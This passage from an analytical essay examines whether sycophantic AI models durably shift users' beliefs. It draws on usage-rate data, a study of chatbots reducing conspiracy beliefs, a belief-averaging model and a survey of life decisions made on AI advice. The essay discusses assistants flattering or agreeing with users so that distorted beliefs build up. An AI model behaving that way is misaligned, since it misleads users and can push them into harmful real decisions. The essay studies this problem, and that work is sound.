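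Any effect that builds up over time depends on how distorted conversations are distributed among users. If they fell on users at random, about 30% of people who had two conversations a day would have at least one within a year. If a small group of users accounted for most of them, that group might be having them daily, while nearly everyone else would have none. The 19 logs suggest that at least some cases are concentrated in this way, but the published rates can't show the overall distribution because they cover only one week and don't follow people from one conversation to the next.

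The rates may also understate or overstate sycophancy. They miss users who quietly become convinced and close the window, because the tools have nothing to detect. They may also count users who arrived with a distorted belief that the assistant did nothing to create, or who picked up a false one from an honest mistake in a reply. The figures are most useful as a check on the scale of the visible problem. They make it hard to believe that typical users are openly losing touch with reality, but they are little help in judging smaller shifts of the kind that Rathje and colleagues measured.

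### Beliefs that stay changed

In one experiment, conversations with a chatbot that disagreed with participants changed their beliefs for months. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded significantly two months later.

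Models are much newer now, but the result is still relevant to whether opinions become entrenched. Conspiracy theories have a reputation for resisting argument, and many participants had probably held theirs for years, often among other believers. If a few minutes of specific counter-evidence can weaken such a belief, a few weeks of agreement from an assistant seem unlikely to make an ordinary opinion impossible to change. However, most participants still believed the theory to some degree, and none had spent the previous month with an assistant that supported it. The experiment also gave them the counter-evidence, while a user of an agreeable assistant outside a study would have to ask for it or come across it elsewhere.

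The durability of the change is less reassuring. Arguments against a belief can have an effect that lasts two months, so the fourth premise can't be dismissed by assuming that an assistant's influence on a person's views wears off overnight. Arguments for a belief might have an equally lasting effect, though it may be smaller at first, since people usually know the case for their own side already. The effect of praise without reasons could fade faster than that of either kind of argument.

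Lasting change also affects what the averaging rule predicts. In that rule, Joan's original position is an anchor that keeps pulling her back, so if she stopped using the assistant, she would drift towards 2 again. A shift that survives for two months suggests that new reasons can move the anchor. With the anchor fixed at 2, a mild overshoot of 20% took Joan only to about 2.86. If the anchor instead moves each time to where she last settled, she reaches about 4.1 after a second series of conversations and about 4.6 after a third, even though the assistant's replies never go past 5.

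Nobody has measured whether people's anchors move like this after agreement. Researchers could measure this by having people discuss the same subject in several conversations, recording their position at the start and end of each, and giving them a good opposing argument some weeks after the last conversation.

A change can also last because someone acts on it. Lee cites a survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI by South Korea's health ministry and a public research institute. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey did not cover whether the assistant had simply agreed with what they already wanted to do. But if someone resigns because of a passing conviction, the resignation remains after the conviction fades, and they may then look for reasons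 to think they were right.
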